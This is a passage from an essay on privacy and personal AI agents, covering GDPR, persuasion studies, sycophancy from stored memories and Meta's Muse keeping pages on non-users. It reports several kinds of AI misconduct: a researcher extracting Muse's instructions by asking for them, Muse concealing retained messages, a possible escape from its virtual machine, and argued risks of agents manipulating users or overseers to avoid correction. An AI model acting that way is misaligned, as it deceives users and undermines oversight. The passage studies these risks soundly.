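Article 9 covers only certain categories of data, such as health, sexual orientation, political opinions, and religious or philosophical beliefs. It does not cover age, income or location, which GPT-4 inferred from Reddit comments. But a model of someone's values would almost certainly include political or philosophical beliefs. And if data count as sensitive whenever someone could deduce a sensitive fact from them, nearly every mailbox contains sensitive data, and the amount will grow as better models deduce more. A user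 can lift the prohibition for his own data by giving explicit consent, but a friend who reveals her sexual orientation by mentioning her wife in an email to him has not consented.

The best reply is that drawing inferences about people is an ordinary part of knowing them. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses the principle that a person who gives up privacy over some information also gives it up over whatever others infer from it. A friend who notices that a woman has turned down wine all evening may guess that she is pregnant, and it would be strange to accuse the friend of violating her privacy. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, describe an executive assistant who knows that the boss prefers an aisle seat, anticipates when the boss will want coffee, and knows the boss's mother's maiden name. The boss never told the assistant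 to infer these needs, and finds the arrangement too convenient to worry about.

This comparison justifies a good deal of profiling, since it would be odd to let a human assistant notice that Robb dislikes surprises but forbid an agent to do the same. But a friend can hardly help noticing things, whereas a company decides to build software that looks for them. People also know roughly what their friends know about them. Mala Bhargava, a technology columnist for Mint, found out how much ChatGPT seemed to know about her only because she asked it to write her a letter from the future. She was unnerved that it seemed to know her better than most of her friends did. Frazier and Joseph worry that an agent might also draw false or unwelcome conclusions about its user from conversations with other people, and that the user would not know how to find or correct them.

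The comparison with an assistant is mainly useful for answering the user's complaint about being profiled. The boss hired the assistant and can dismiss him, but the people who write to the boss can do neither. They might expect an assistant to remember what they can't eat, because they mentioned it for that purpose, but they would not expect him to study their letters for signs of illness.

### Having to reveal oneself

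A person may willingly tell an agent everything it knows about them and still resent having had to. In *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, Jonathan Wolff (1998) made a similar complaint against luck egalitarianism, the view that society should compensate people for bad luck but not for their own choices. To apply that view, the state has to know who is badly off through lack of talent. An unemployed man who has tried hard to find work would have to show officials that nobody wants what he can do. He gets his money and ends up better off, but having to argue for his own inadequacy undermines his self-respect. Wolff calls this "shameful revelation" and holds that a state can disrespect people in this way even while it treats them fairly.

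*What's So Shameful About Shameful Revelations?* replies that in an ideal egalitarian society nobody would think a person's worth depends on marketable talent, so nobody would be ashamed of having little of it. This may successfully defend luck egalitarianism as an ideal, but it does little to help people who use agents now, because they live among others who do think less of them for debts or failed exams.

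Wolff's argument is weaker against an agent than against a state. A user who keeps quiet gets worse service, whereas a citizen who keeps quiet may go hungry and cannot take his claim to a different state. The user also reveals things to a program rather than to an official in person. Users are still under some pressure to confess because, as Yang and colleagues observe, an agent performs better the more its user reveals. That pressure would be closer to the pressure a state exerts if people needed an agent to get a job interview or see a doctor.

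The argument does carry over when an agent makes ordinary decent treatment depend on people revealing something private. An agent might send out addresses by default and make an exception only for users who give it a reason. A woman who has fled a violent partner would then have to tell it her story to get a protection that takes almost no effort to provide. An agent that checks with every user before sending an address would protect her just as well without asking why. Even where people's wishes differ, an agent can ask for an instruction without asking for the reason. Robb could tell it that he wants to approve each pickup and not say what he is afraid of, if anything.

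An agent that knows too little about people can also harm them. Frazier and Joseph imagine a user who tells an agent to forget a peanut allergy and, months later, asks it to order lunch. A spring roll with peanut sauce puts the user in hospital. This argument also applies to people other than the user, because a dinner guest with an allergy is safer if the host's agent knows about it. But it justifies knowing only the facts on which someone's safety depends, not making a general study of the person. It also doesn't justify searching a guest's old messages for an allergy when the agent could ask every guest what they can't eat.

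### Wrongful beliefs

In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Rima Basu (2019) argues that people have a moral claim on what others believe about them as well as on how others act towards them. Basu opens with a conference dinner where a diner, Jim, mistakes another guest returning from the restroom for a waiter. He asks the guest where his water is, saying he requested a refill fifteen minutes ago. If he made this mistake because of the guest's skin colour, an apology for his tone would not cover everything that went wrong.

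Well-supported beliefs can hurt people too. *Doxastic Wronging* (Basu and Schroeder, 2018) describes a recovering alcoholic who drinks nothing at a party but comes home smelling of wine that someone spilled on him. His partner concludes that he has started drinking again, and he can feel wronged by that conclusion alone.

Many philosophers are puzzled by the idea that a belief can wrong someone, for reasons that Marušić and White (2018) set out in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* A belief should depend on what is true, and whether it would hurt someone has no bearing on that. If the evidence already counts against the belief, the moral complaint seems to add nothing. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* goes further and rejects the idea. It argues that someone who reasons badly deserves criticism but typically wrongs nobody and owes nobody an apology.

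In *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (2021), Basu argues that beliefs are part of our relationships with one another. One might say, for example, that being a good partner to a recovering alcoholic includes being slow to believe that he has relapsed.

This answer suggests defending agents on the ground that no human reads what they store. Frazier and Joseph describe an agent that notices its user going to the pub after days with more than three hours of meetings and starts reserving a table, although the user wants to cut back on drinking. Suppose its memory also contains the line "drinks to cope with work", which nobody ever reads. The agent is not the user's partner or friend, and it may not believe anything. If a belief wrongs someone because of their relationship with the believer, an unread line in a database does not wrong the user as a partner's suspicion would. Unlike consent, this defence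 applies equally to people who never chose the agent.

This defence works only while nobody reads the line. If the agent tells a colleague that the user will probably be in the pub, the colleague may start to believe the same thing about him. The defence also doesn't answer the complaint that information has left its original setting. The legal scholar Charles Fried, whom Shmatikov quotes in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, held that privacy is not just "an absence of information about us in the minds of others" but control over that information. A user can lose that control to a program as well as to a person.

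How the agent stores its guess also matters. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) argues that beliefs can wrong people but that credences, which are degrees of confidence, cannot. Someone who forms a belief closes the inquiry, while someone who is only 70% confident leaves it open. A profile made of probabilities might therefore not wrong the person profiled. But according to Frazier and Joseph, agents typically store memories as separate conclusions in ordinary language. A note such as "Drinks to cope with work" has no probability attached, so the agent may treat it as settled the next time it uses it.

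The puzzle about wrongful belief, which arises when the evidence supports a hurtful belief, is also easier to avoid in an agent's case. Evidence about what people value often supports several explanations equally well, as it did even in the ultimatum game. The user in the pub may be drinking to cope with work, or he may go there to see his friends. If the record fits both explanations, an agent loses no accuracy by asking him instead of recording the more insulting one as fact.

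## How knowledge of a person's values can be used to influence them

Someone can use a profile against the person it describes, even if it is accurate and the person gave it willingly. A car salesman who knows that a customer worries about his children's safety can use that worry to show him the car with the best crash rating or to sell him a warranty he doesn't need. Critics of the modelling requirement say that an agent like Muse would be in the salesman's position, because what it must know about its users to serve them would also help it steer them.

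### The case against modelling people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made this objection in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Kumar was a researcher at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. They were thinking of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems far more capable than today's shopping assistants, and they wanted researchers to put more effort into designs that model people as little as possible. They used "human model" to mean anything a system learns about what people prefer, approve of or think.

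Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that a system's work is harder to check when the system knows what people approve of. Suppose an AI is to design a transit network for a new city, and engineers first test it on invented cities. If the system knows only about transport, a design that looks good to the engineers probably is good. If it also knows what people approve of, it may have found a design that merely looks good, which could be easier to produce than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that a high score is weaker evidence of what the student knows. Similarly, an agent that knew its user well would know which explanation of a bad sale would satisfy him.

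Leaving out human models doesn't entirely remove this problem. Engineers fix the flaws they notice, so the flaws that remain tend to be ones that mislead them. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it applies only when engineers revise the system, not every time the system searches for an answer.

They also worry about bugs. A faulty system with no model of human preferences will probably do something useless, while one that represents those preferences could do something people specifically hate. In their toy example, a reversed plus or minus sign makes the system pursue the opposite of what people value. A system trying to hide its activities could also use a good model of human psychology to predict which mistakes its overseers would make. This is why they warn that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". More speculatively,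 they worry that a detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, or might contain something with aims of its own, though they think human modelling raises the second risk only slightly.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models would have significant drawbacks. Explicit instructions usually leave out something people care about, and a system without a human model has no obvious way to fill the gap. The task itself also reveals something about people, since a transit network is for passengers and even an abstract puzzle carries information about whoever set it. And a system that excelled at proving theorems would still leave people to work out how to use it to make the world better. Kumar and Garrabrant say their arguments are not meant to be decisive.

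One reply is that people make a system safer by checking both its reasoning and its output, and the system inevitably learns about the people who check it. Giving up that oversight could be more dangerous than letting the system learn about its overseers. Another reply is that how much a system has to know about people depends largely on its task. An agent that negotiates with strangers needs to know more than a physics program, which can manage with very little. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep human models out of some scientific systems, but it is less helpful for deciding how to build Muse.

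Developers of personal agents can mostly no longer avoid human models. The language models inside these agents learn from text that people wrote, and Kumar and Garrabrant expected such training to make human models much more likely. Strimling and colleagues found that language models already predict everyday norms better than almost any individual does. Developers can still decide whether to add a profile of the user, so it matters how much extra influence a profile gives.

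### What personal information adds to persuasion

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT matched to a reader's psychological profile had significantly more influence than messages it had not matched.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people each debate GPT-4 or another person live, on randomly assigned sides of questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 had instructions to exploit these facts. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows the odds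 of agreeing more with the opponent's side, relative to debates between two people who had no such information.

| Opponent | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% (not statistically significant) |
| A person with it | −15.7% (not statistically significant) |

The 81.2% compares GPT-4 with personal information to a human without it, so it combines the effect of the information with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a human. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the first effect. The original article called that difference significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew the claim in September because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. If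 half of the people who debated GPT-4 without personal information ended up above some level of agreement, the best estimate with the information would be about 60%, but anything from 49% to 69% would fit the data.

People still misread the larger figure. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, published in October 2026, cites the 81.2% as evidence that personalisation plays a "decisive" role. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) relied on the same experiment before the correction, and on an unpublished test in which tailored AI messages on Reddit were up to six times as persuasive as messages by humans. That comparison also does not show how persuasive untailored AI messages would have been.

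A much larger study found that personal information helped only slightly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement on a 100-point scale and compared the results with a group that had no persuasive conversation. They personalised the conversations in three ways:

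- They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and the reasons the participant had written for it.
- They trained the model on earlier conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political facts.
- They had a second model, called a reward model, use all this information to pick the most promising of several possible replies.

The average gain from personalisation was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than 1 point in any study. Other changes mattered more:

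| Change | Gain in persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| A reward model picks the replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A reward model picks the replies, open-source models | 2.32 |
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.50 |

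The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personal information increased the effect by less than a twentieth. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but many of those claims were false. When the later GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues compared only 150 debates with 150 others, and their result is compatible with no effect. Their participants also had to argue for a side, and in most groups people tended to become more attached to it. The exception was the group that debated GPT-4 with personal information, so its advantage may have been partly that it did not put people on the defensive. GPT-4 also wrote just one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't present many facts. Knowing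 the listener may matter more when messages are that short, though neither study tested this.

The kind of information might matter too. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring a message to someone's demographics won't work if that person attaches little importance to them. Tailoring to personality or moral convictions should work better. If so, agents required to model people's values would be gathering the most useful kind of information for persuasion, while the two experiments above mostly tested less useful kinds. The results of Matz and colleagues fit this view, but it needs to be tested with a model that is given a person's values and not just their age and party.

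The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended to address the risks of a new flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. One version said it would explain things in terms of the participant's background, and drew analogies from their job or hobbies. The version with neither tailoring nor a warm tone persuaded people most. Adding either one made the assistant less persuasive, but adding both worked about as well as adding neither. The tailoring was conspicuous, though, and an assistant that used what it knew about people without mentioning it might do better.

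The same paper describes a series of political experiments by Lin and colleagues that shows why a comparison group matters. In the first three experiments, every participant got personalised answers, and a later analysis suggested that personalisation was the most effective strategy. In the fourth, the researchers added a group that got answers without personalisation and found no significant difference between the groups.

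In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), language models wrote appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones. A persuader that misjudges people's values, as digital twins often would, may therefore do better not to tailor its appeals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. It attributes the advantage to how much information the systems supplied and how quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

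Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but personal agents talk to people for months. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, another's had summaries of them, and a third's had a summary of a long questionnaire. Afterwards, participants chose which of an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household item to accept. Neither personalised group accepted more of the impossible suggestions than the group whose chatbot had no memory. The group whose chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, by 0.17 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison and did not correct it for the number of comparisons they made.

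After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may put them off. But, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may be the better explanation. The memory group's rate of revealing personal details also grew faster than the control group's, though the memory group didn't report disclosing more. The effect was small, but an agent with memory could build a profile of a user who doesn't realise they are supplying it.

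### Agreeing with what it remembers

A stored profile can cause an agent to mislead its user even when nobody is trying to persuade him. Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user even when he is wrong. Suppose a seller mistakenly believes his old guitar is a rare model, and his agent has stored that belief. When he asks what the guitar is worth, the agent may price it as a rare model instead of checking the serial number.

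*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five language models with three memory systems. The models were more sycophantic with a memory system than when they read the earlier conversations directly. Much of the increase came from turning conversations into stored notes. The notes may lose the user's doubts, so that "I wonder if this guitar is rare" becomes "owns a rare guitar". They might also leave out the model's corrections.

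*PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which stored memories lead to sycophancy. The model may repeat a belief the user once expressed, flatter the user's self-image, or defer to expertise the user has claimed even when the user is clearly wrong. All the test questions were objective, and none asked for an answer from the user's point of view. Because the researchers filled the memories with false or extreme opinions, the test shows how models can fail, not how often they mislead ordinary users. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether assistants endorse exaggerated claims about values or confirm memories they don't have.

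Personal information weakens a model's judgement only in some situations. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalised models were more emotionally in tune with users, but the effect on how well they stuck to their own view depended on the role they were playing. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) attributes the failure to relying on a memory when the task requires factual evidence or newer information. A personal agent can use this distinction to decide when to rely on what it remembers about a user. For example, his remembered preference is the right evidence for which seat he likes on a train, but his belief that his guitar is rare is almost no evidence that it is.

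### What a ban on profiles would prevent

A ban on profiles would reduce some harms more than others, depending on why the agent influences its user badly in the first place.

The company that operates the agent may have a commercial interest in what the user buys. Without profiles, it would find it harder to pick out users who are lonely or in debt and push products at them. This may matter even though personalisation adds little on average, because a small average can hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people. Ireri adds that hardly anyone knows another person across a whole lifetime, which limits how far any one person can influence another. An agent with a permanent memory would not have that limit. But the persuasion experiments suggest that a company without profiles would lose little of its average influence. It could still have its agent recommend the same overpriced insurance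 to everyone and cite plenty of facts in its favour. To prevent this, a regulator would have to restrict what the company may earn from the agent's advice, or make it disclose those earnings.

Training can also reward a model for pleasing people, so it may learn to please them when it should correct them. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about this gap between approval and real preferences. A ban would remove the extra sycophancy that comes from stored memories, but it would not change the habit itself, because users state their opinions in the conversation anyway. To change the habit, developers would need to reward correct answers that users dislike.

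A misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its designers did not intend, might manipulate its user to avoid correction. A ban on profiles would deny it some details but leave it most of what it needs, because it would have learned how people think from its training text and could infer a good deal about its user from a single mailbox. This harm most concerns Kumar and Garrabrant, who propose training some systems without exposing them to human models, a much broader measure than deleting a user's profile.

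### Telling help from manipulation

Defenders of the modelling requirement can reply that an agent cannot tell whether it is helping or manipulating its user unless it knows what the user values. Suppose an agent warns a woman that the last cheap train ticket to her mother's town will soon be gone. The warning helps her if she has been meaning to visit and keeps putting it off, but the same warning exploits a weakness if she is trying to spend less and tends to panic about missing a bargain.

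This works for honest influence, such as reminders, warnings and decisions about which option to show first. But an agent can recognise a lot of manipulation from its methods alone. The agent does not need to know anything about the woman to see that it should not invent a ticket shortage or hide its commission. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues told to argue with facts made many false claims, and those claims were objectionable whatever the listener valued.

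Knowing someone's values also doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a swindler may understand his victim perfectly. An agent needs the right aim as well. With that aim, it could ask the woman if she wants to hear about expiring fares, to find out whether the warning about the train ticket is welcome.

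## People who are profiled without using the agent

An agent can ask its user whether she wants to hear about expiring train fares, and she can delete what it remembers or stop using it. Her mother can't do either and may not even know the agent exists, but her daughter's messages could reveal that she lives alone, that she has been ill, and what the two of them argue about. Because the agent's actions affect the mother, the most demanding version of the modelling requirement would have the agent study her values too, even though she never agreed to it.

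### Whether respect requires study

Defenders of the requirement can point out that treating people well takes attention. Drivers owe pedestrians some care, which requires watching them, and a pedestrian who wants to cross safely can't reasonably complain that drivers look at her.

But this justifies much less than a profile. The driver looks for a few seconds at what is in plain view and keeps no record. Following a particular woman for a week to learn how she crosses roads might help him drive more safely past her, but she would be right to object.

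A person can also choose not to press a claim. Someone entitled to quiet at night might rather put up with an occasional party than have a neighbour log when her lights go out. If the neighbour keeps the log for her benefit anyway, he takes that choice away from her.

Many people would mind if a friend's software studied them. An agent that had to infer such a person's norms from their conduct before acting would violate their norm against being studied in the course of discovering it. The agent could avoid this by assuming from the start that non-users don't want to be studied, but that limit would not come from an estimate of this particular person's norms.

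The agent still may not ignore a person who doesn't use it. She can demand that it not lie to her, expose her secrets or put her in danger, and it can usually meet those demands without profiling her. Her claim to have her norms respected concerns how others act towards her, so anyone who wants to collect information about her needs a separate justification.

### The pages Muse keeps on other people

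Meta's agent Muse already keeps such files, though for a different purpose. Infobae's *Muse, la IA de Meta, usa los datos de los usuarios* (2026) describes how Karan Joshi, an independent security researcher, obtained Muse's internal instructions by asking Muse, in the ordinary chat window, to copy and share its own software files. He gave them to WIRED, which published its findings in early October.

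The instructions require "a page for every person in the user's life". An hourly process gathers information about relatives, partners, friends, colleagues and even people the user follows on social media. A page may start almost empty and grow over time. Its fixed headings cover facts, history, the relationship, things the person and the user have in common, and open threads between them. Infobae describes a sixth heading as the state of the relationship, while Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it* describes it as ways to strengthen the relationship. The entries can include house moves, shared savings goals, birthdays and past arguments, if the user's conversations or connections contain traces of them.

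Muse has to work from evidence and is instructed that an invented detail is worse than a gap. This rule is sensible, but it can't protect people from a user's mistakes. If a user tells Muse that a colleague took credit for the user's work, Muse can record this without inventing anything, even though the colleague may remember it differently. Thomas reports in *Muse : l'IA de Meta prépare des fiches sur vos proches* that the developer Peter James examined Muse's files in September and found background tasks that check new information against the original messages. These checks can confirm that the user complained about the colleague, but not that the complaint was fair.

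TIME also investigated Muse and found, according to Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise*, that it updates its profile of the user every hour from the chats, messages and emails it has accessed, and analyses each day's conversations at night. The profile can record how the user met people and any tensions or alliances between them. Muse can also infer goals the user has never stated and work out which prompts the user responds to. One internal example suggests that short nudges may work better after 10 pm.

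These pages would not satisfy the modelling requirement even if everyone accepted it, because they describe other people's place in the user's life. A page might record that a man quarrelled with his sister over their mother's care, and perhaps how he could reconcile with her. None of the reported headings covers what the sister would object to, such as an agent forwarding her messages. Daniel Roberts, a spokesman for Meta, told WIRED that any agent needs context about its user and the people around them to be useful. For example, Muse can remember that the sender of an invoice is the plumber the user hired before, or which flowers the user's partner likes. The partner may enjoy the flowers, but Roberts's reason for keeping the information is the user's convenience, which has to outweigh the partner's interest in privacy.

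### What people have observed

An agent may do less than its designers instruct it to do. When Amanda Caswell, the AI editor of Tom's Guide, asked her Muse what information it had, it produced little that she had not told it. Its answer included her three children, her job, where the family lived and that they were a "soccer family". It had even less on people outside her household, and none of their names.

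Caswell had connected few services, so her result is weak evidence of what Muse would store for someone who gave it ten years of email. A better test would be to examine the agents of people who had connected their inboxes and ask those people's friends and relatives to check the pages. James found tasks that maintain pages about the user's relationships, but he studied only one environment. Thomas notes that the published work does not prove that Muse reads everyone's messages or contacts without authorisation. Meta did not dispute TIME's findings.

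Users can tell Muse to forget something, but TIME found that this does not necessarily remove the message in which the information appeared. Muse also has instructions not to draw attention to the difference. Deleting a note but keeping the message can be reasonable, since a user may want Muse to drop a subject without losing an old conversation, but the user needs to know whether the message was deleted too. A non-user is in a worse position because she can only ask her friend to have Muse forget her divorce. He may then tell her in good faith that the information is gone while the message is still there. If the hourly process read the message again, it could restore the note, though nobody has shown Muse doing this.

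Muse's instructions also let agents share "de-identified" lessons, including which types of nudge persuade people. Meta says it removes identifying information first. If it does this well, a lesson such as "short reminders work better late in the evening" doesn't expose anyone, but it may still help people who want to influence others. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, general techniques increased persuasion much more than personal details did, so lessons pooled from millions of users could be more useful for this than any individual's page.

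### How far Meta's safeguards protect non-users

Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a separate simulated computer in Meta's cloud that other users and agents cannot reach. Tom's Guide points out that the WIRED findings are therefore not evidence that Meta is building a single profile of every non-user. A woman with thirty friends on Muse might have thirty short pages about her that nobody ever combines, which is considerably better for her than one long page. This depends on the machines staying separate, and Xataka's *Muse es el nuevo agente IA de Meta* mentions a report by the technology outlet 404 Media that Meta made last-minute fixes because a Muse could have escaped from its machine.

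Meta also says that it does not share users' conversations, or the data in their virtual machines, with its advertising systems. This removes an obvious commercial motive for studying users' friends. However, Meta lets users opt out of having their interactions train its AI models, which implies that it can use the interactions of anyone who doesn't. A user's choice not to opt out also covers whatever the conversation contains about other people.

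The remaining safeguards are controls for the user, who can inspect Muse's files, review a log of its activity, wipe its memory and disconnect outside services. Infobae observes that only the person who installed Muse has these controls. Someone else who appears in its pages can't open her page to correct a mistake, and may have no way of learning that it exists. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, complained to WIRED that people give AI systems far more information about themselves than they get back. The imbalance is greater for non-users, who get nothing back and don't know they are giving information.

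### What the law requires

The GDPR does not apply to what a private individual does with personal data in a "purely personal or household activity". A man doesn't need his brother's permission to list him in an address book or complain about him in a diary. Recital 18, part of the explanatory text before the articles, says that correspondence and social networking can also count as household activities, but that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for them. A user who tells Muse about her sister's divorce is therefore probably exempt, while Meta is not.

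The user's exemption has limits. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice denied it to a Swedish church volunteer who had posted details about her colleagues on a public web page, including one colleague's foot injury. In *Ryneš* (2014), the court denied it to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath, even though vandals had attacked his house. Anyone who used Muse to publish remarks about the neighbours, or to keep records on customers for a small business, would probably lose the exemption too.

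The GDPR places most duties on the controller, who decides why and how to process the data, and fewer on a processor, who follows the controller's instructions. Meta could argue that it is only a processor working for the user. That is plausible when a user asks Muse to summarise a letter, but much harder to maintain for an hourly process that Meta chose to create and whose headings it chose. A company that uses the data to train models or improve its product is pursuing its own purposes.

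A controller needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. The GDPR lists six, but two of them, legal obligations and public tasks, rarely concern a personal agent. The others fit non-users badly:

| Legal basis | Whether it could cover a non-user |
|---|---|
| Consent | Only if the non-user agrees, since a user cannot consent for another adult |
| Contract | No, because the non-user has no contract with the company |
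| Vital interests | Only in an emergency, such as telling a paramedic about an allergy |
| Legitimate interests | Possibly, if the processing is necessary and the non-user's interests do not outweigh it |

Meta would mostly have to rely on legitimate interests. These can be the user's interests as well as the company's, so Meta could cite a brother's wish to remember his sister's birthday. Storing the date is necessary for that and hardly harms her. A record of their old quarrels is harder to justify, because he needs it less and it could hurt her more. Her reasonable expectations also matter, and few people expect a message to a friend to be used in an hourly update on the friendship.

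A company cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to process the sensitive data that Article 9 protects, such as the political and philosophical beliefs in almost any model of someone's values. To model a non-user, it would usually need her explicit consent, unless she has clearly made the information public herself. A company that took the modelling requirement literally would therefore need consent from almost everyone its users know who hasn't made their beliefs public.

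When a company gets data about a person from someone else, Article 14 requires it to tell that person who holds the data, why and on what legal basis, where the data came from, and what rights they have. The company must do this within a month, or in its first message if it uses the data to contact them. An agent that sends out dinner invitations could easily include a short notice with each one.

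Notifying people whom the agent never contacts can do harm. If a woman tells her agent that she is afraid of her husband, a notice telling him that the agent holds information about him, and that it came from her, could put her in danger. Article 14 makes an exception where informing people is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. The company must then protect them in other ways, including by publishing information about the processing. Meta would probably rely on this exception and publish a general notice. People would learn from it that Muse may hold pages about non-users, but not whether it holds one about them.

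A non-user can also ask a company what it holds about her, and can object to processing based on legitimate interests. Separate virtual machines make these rights harder to use. Meta would have to search millions of them for one person, and might need a central list of objectors to honour their objections permanently. Meta also plans to encrypt the machines with keys that only users hold, which would stop the company from reading a non-user's page but also from showing it to her.

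### What regulators have done

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) intervened over an agent's data on non-users in November 2026. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) reports that the DPC asked X to stop training AI models on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about third parties. X confirmed that it had stopped. The DPC supervises X, Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI under the GDPR because their European headquarters are in Ireland, as The Insider's *Ирландский регулятор заставил компанию Илона Маска перестать обучать ИИ* explains.

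DPC commissioner Dale Sunderland described the case to POLITICO. According to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*, Grok Bot had begun collecting this material for training in late October. Third-party data here means information about one person that passes between two others, such as holiday photos that someone sends to a friend who uses the agent. It also includes personal data that the agent collects on the internet. X did not respond to POLITICO's request for comment.

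X agreed to a request, so the pause is not a finding that it broke the law. The DPC is still establishing what happened. Sunderland said that running AI agents is not a problem in itself, but that regulators must examine whether companies may lawfully use what the agents collect to train models. He is right to treat training separately. Someone who appears in a friend's holiday photos might expect the friend's agent to file them, but she has much less reason to expect X to train its models on them, and her friend gets no direct benefit from that training. Because training is a separate question, X's pause does not settle whether an agent may keep a page about her for her friend's own use.

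In 2024, when court proceedings over X's chatbot Grok ended, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, for an opinion on AI models that would cover third-party data. The board answered that December that legitimate interests could justify training on personal data in some cases. The DPC then opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully trained Grok on EU users' public posts (Data Protection Commission, 2025). Unlike those users, who wrote the posts themselves, people who appear in a friend's photos may have posted nothing.

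Sunderland said that, besides the Grok Bot case, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) was talking to another company, which he did not name because it had not yet started processing such data. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, the commission said it had been engaging in recent weeks with several global technology companies about agents, similar tools and related training.

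In the UK, which kept the GDPR in amended form after leaving the EU, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) engaged with Meta before Muse launched there. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) stresses that "the wider public", as well as users, must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The controls Meta has described do not meet that standard because they are available only to users. Meta has also agreed to a monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO, but it is voluntary.

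Malcolm (2026) writes in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that the ICO expects companies to build privacy into agents from the outset and to reduce risks to the wider public as well as to users. The ICO accepts that agents raise new legal questions and plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. Malcolm also reports that the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of privacy regulators, adopted a resolution on privacy-protective agentic AI in the last week of November. The ICO co-sponsored the resolution, but the assembly's resolutions do not bind companies.

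Until the guidance arrives, the ICO advises consumers to connect few accounts at first and to think carefully before giving an agent information about other people. Caswell's sparse results suggest that such restraint can limit what an agent learns about a user's friends, but the friends have to rely on the user to exercise it.

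## Acting for people without a model of their values

An agent that could serve its user well without knowing what anyone values would not need to profile the user or her friends. Developers have tried to build such agents by having them obey instructions within fixed permissions, ask when they are unsure, keep people's options open, or prefer reversible actions. All of these methods still need some information about people, though usually much less than a model of their values.

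### Obeying instructions within permissions

Under a permission system, an agent doesn't have to guess what anyone wants, because it only has to know what its user has allowed. Muse submits each proposed action to Sentinel, a separate program it cannot override. According to SiliconANGLE, the system looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and asks the user for approval if it finds none. Axios reports that a permission can cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time.

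The method fails in Robb's sale because such a system can work as designed and still do something its user would have refused. It could not enforce his wish to approve each deal, because the permission he had granted did not include that condition. According to a column in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, Muse later explained that it had wrongly treated his approval of automatic messages and the pickup address he had supplied as permission to send the address to buyers. A language model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of why it acted that way.

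Narrower permissions would help. Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves* describes controls that let Walmart's customers require approval for every purchase an agent makes, or let it spend up to a limit such as $50 or $100 without asking. A spending limit works well because the price measures most of what a shopper stands to lose. No similar number measures what a seller stands to lose when an agent sends out their home address. Meta could add a separate permission for that, but its engineers would have to anticipate this concern and every other one sellers have, relying on their own model of what people in general mind.

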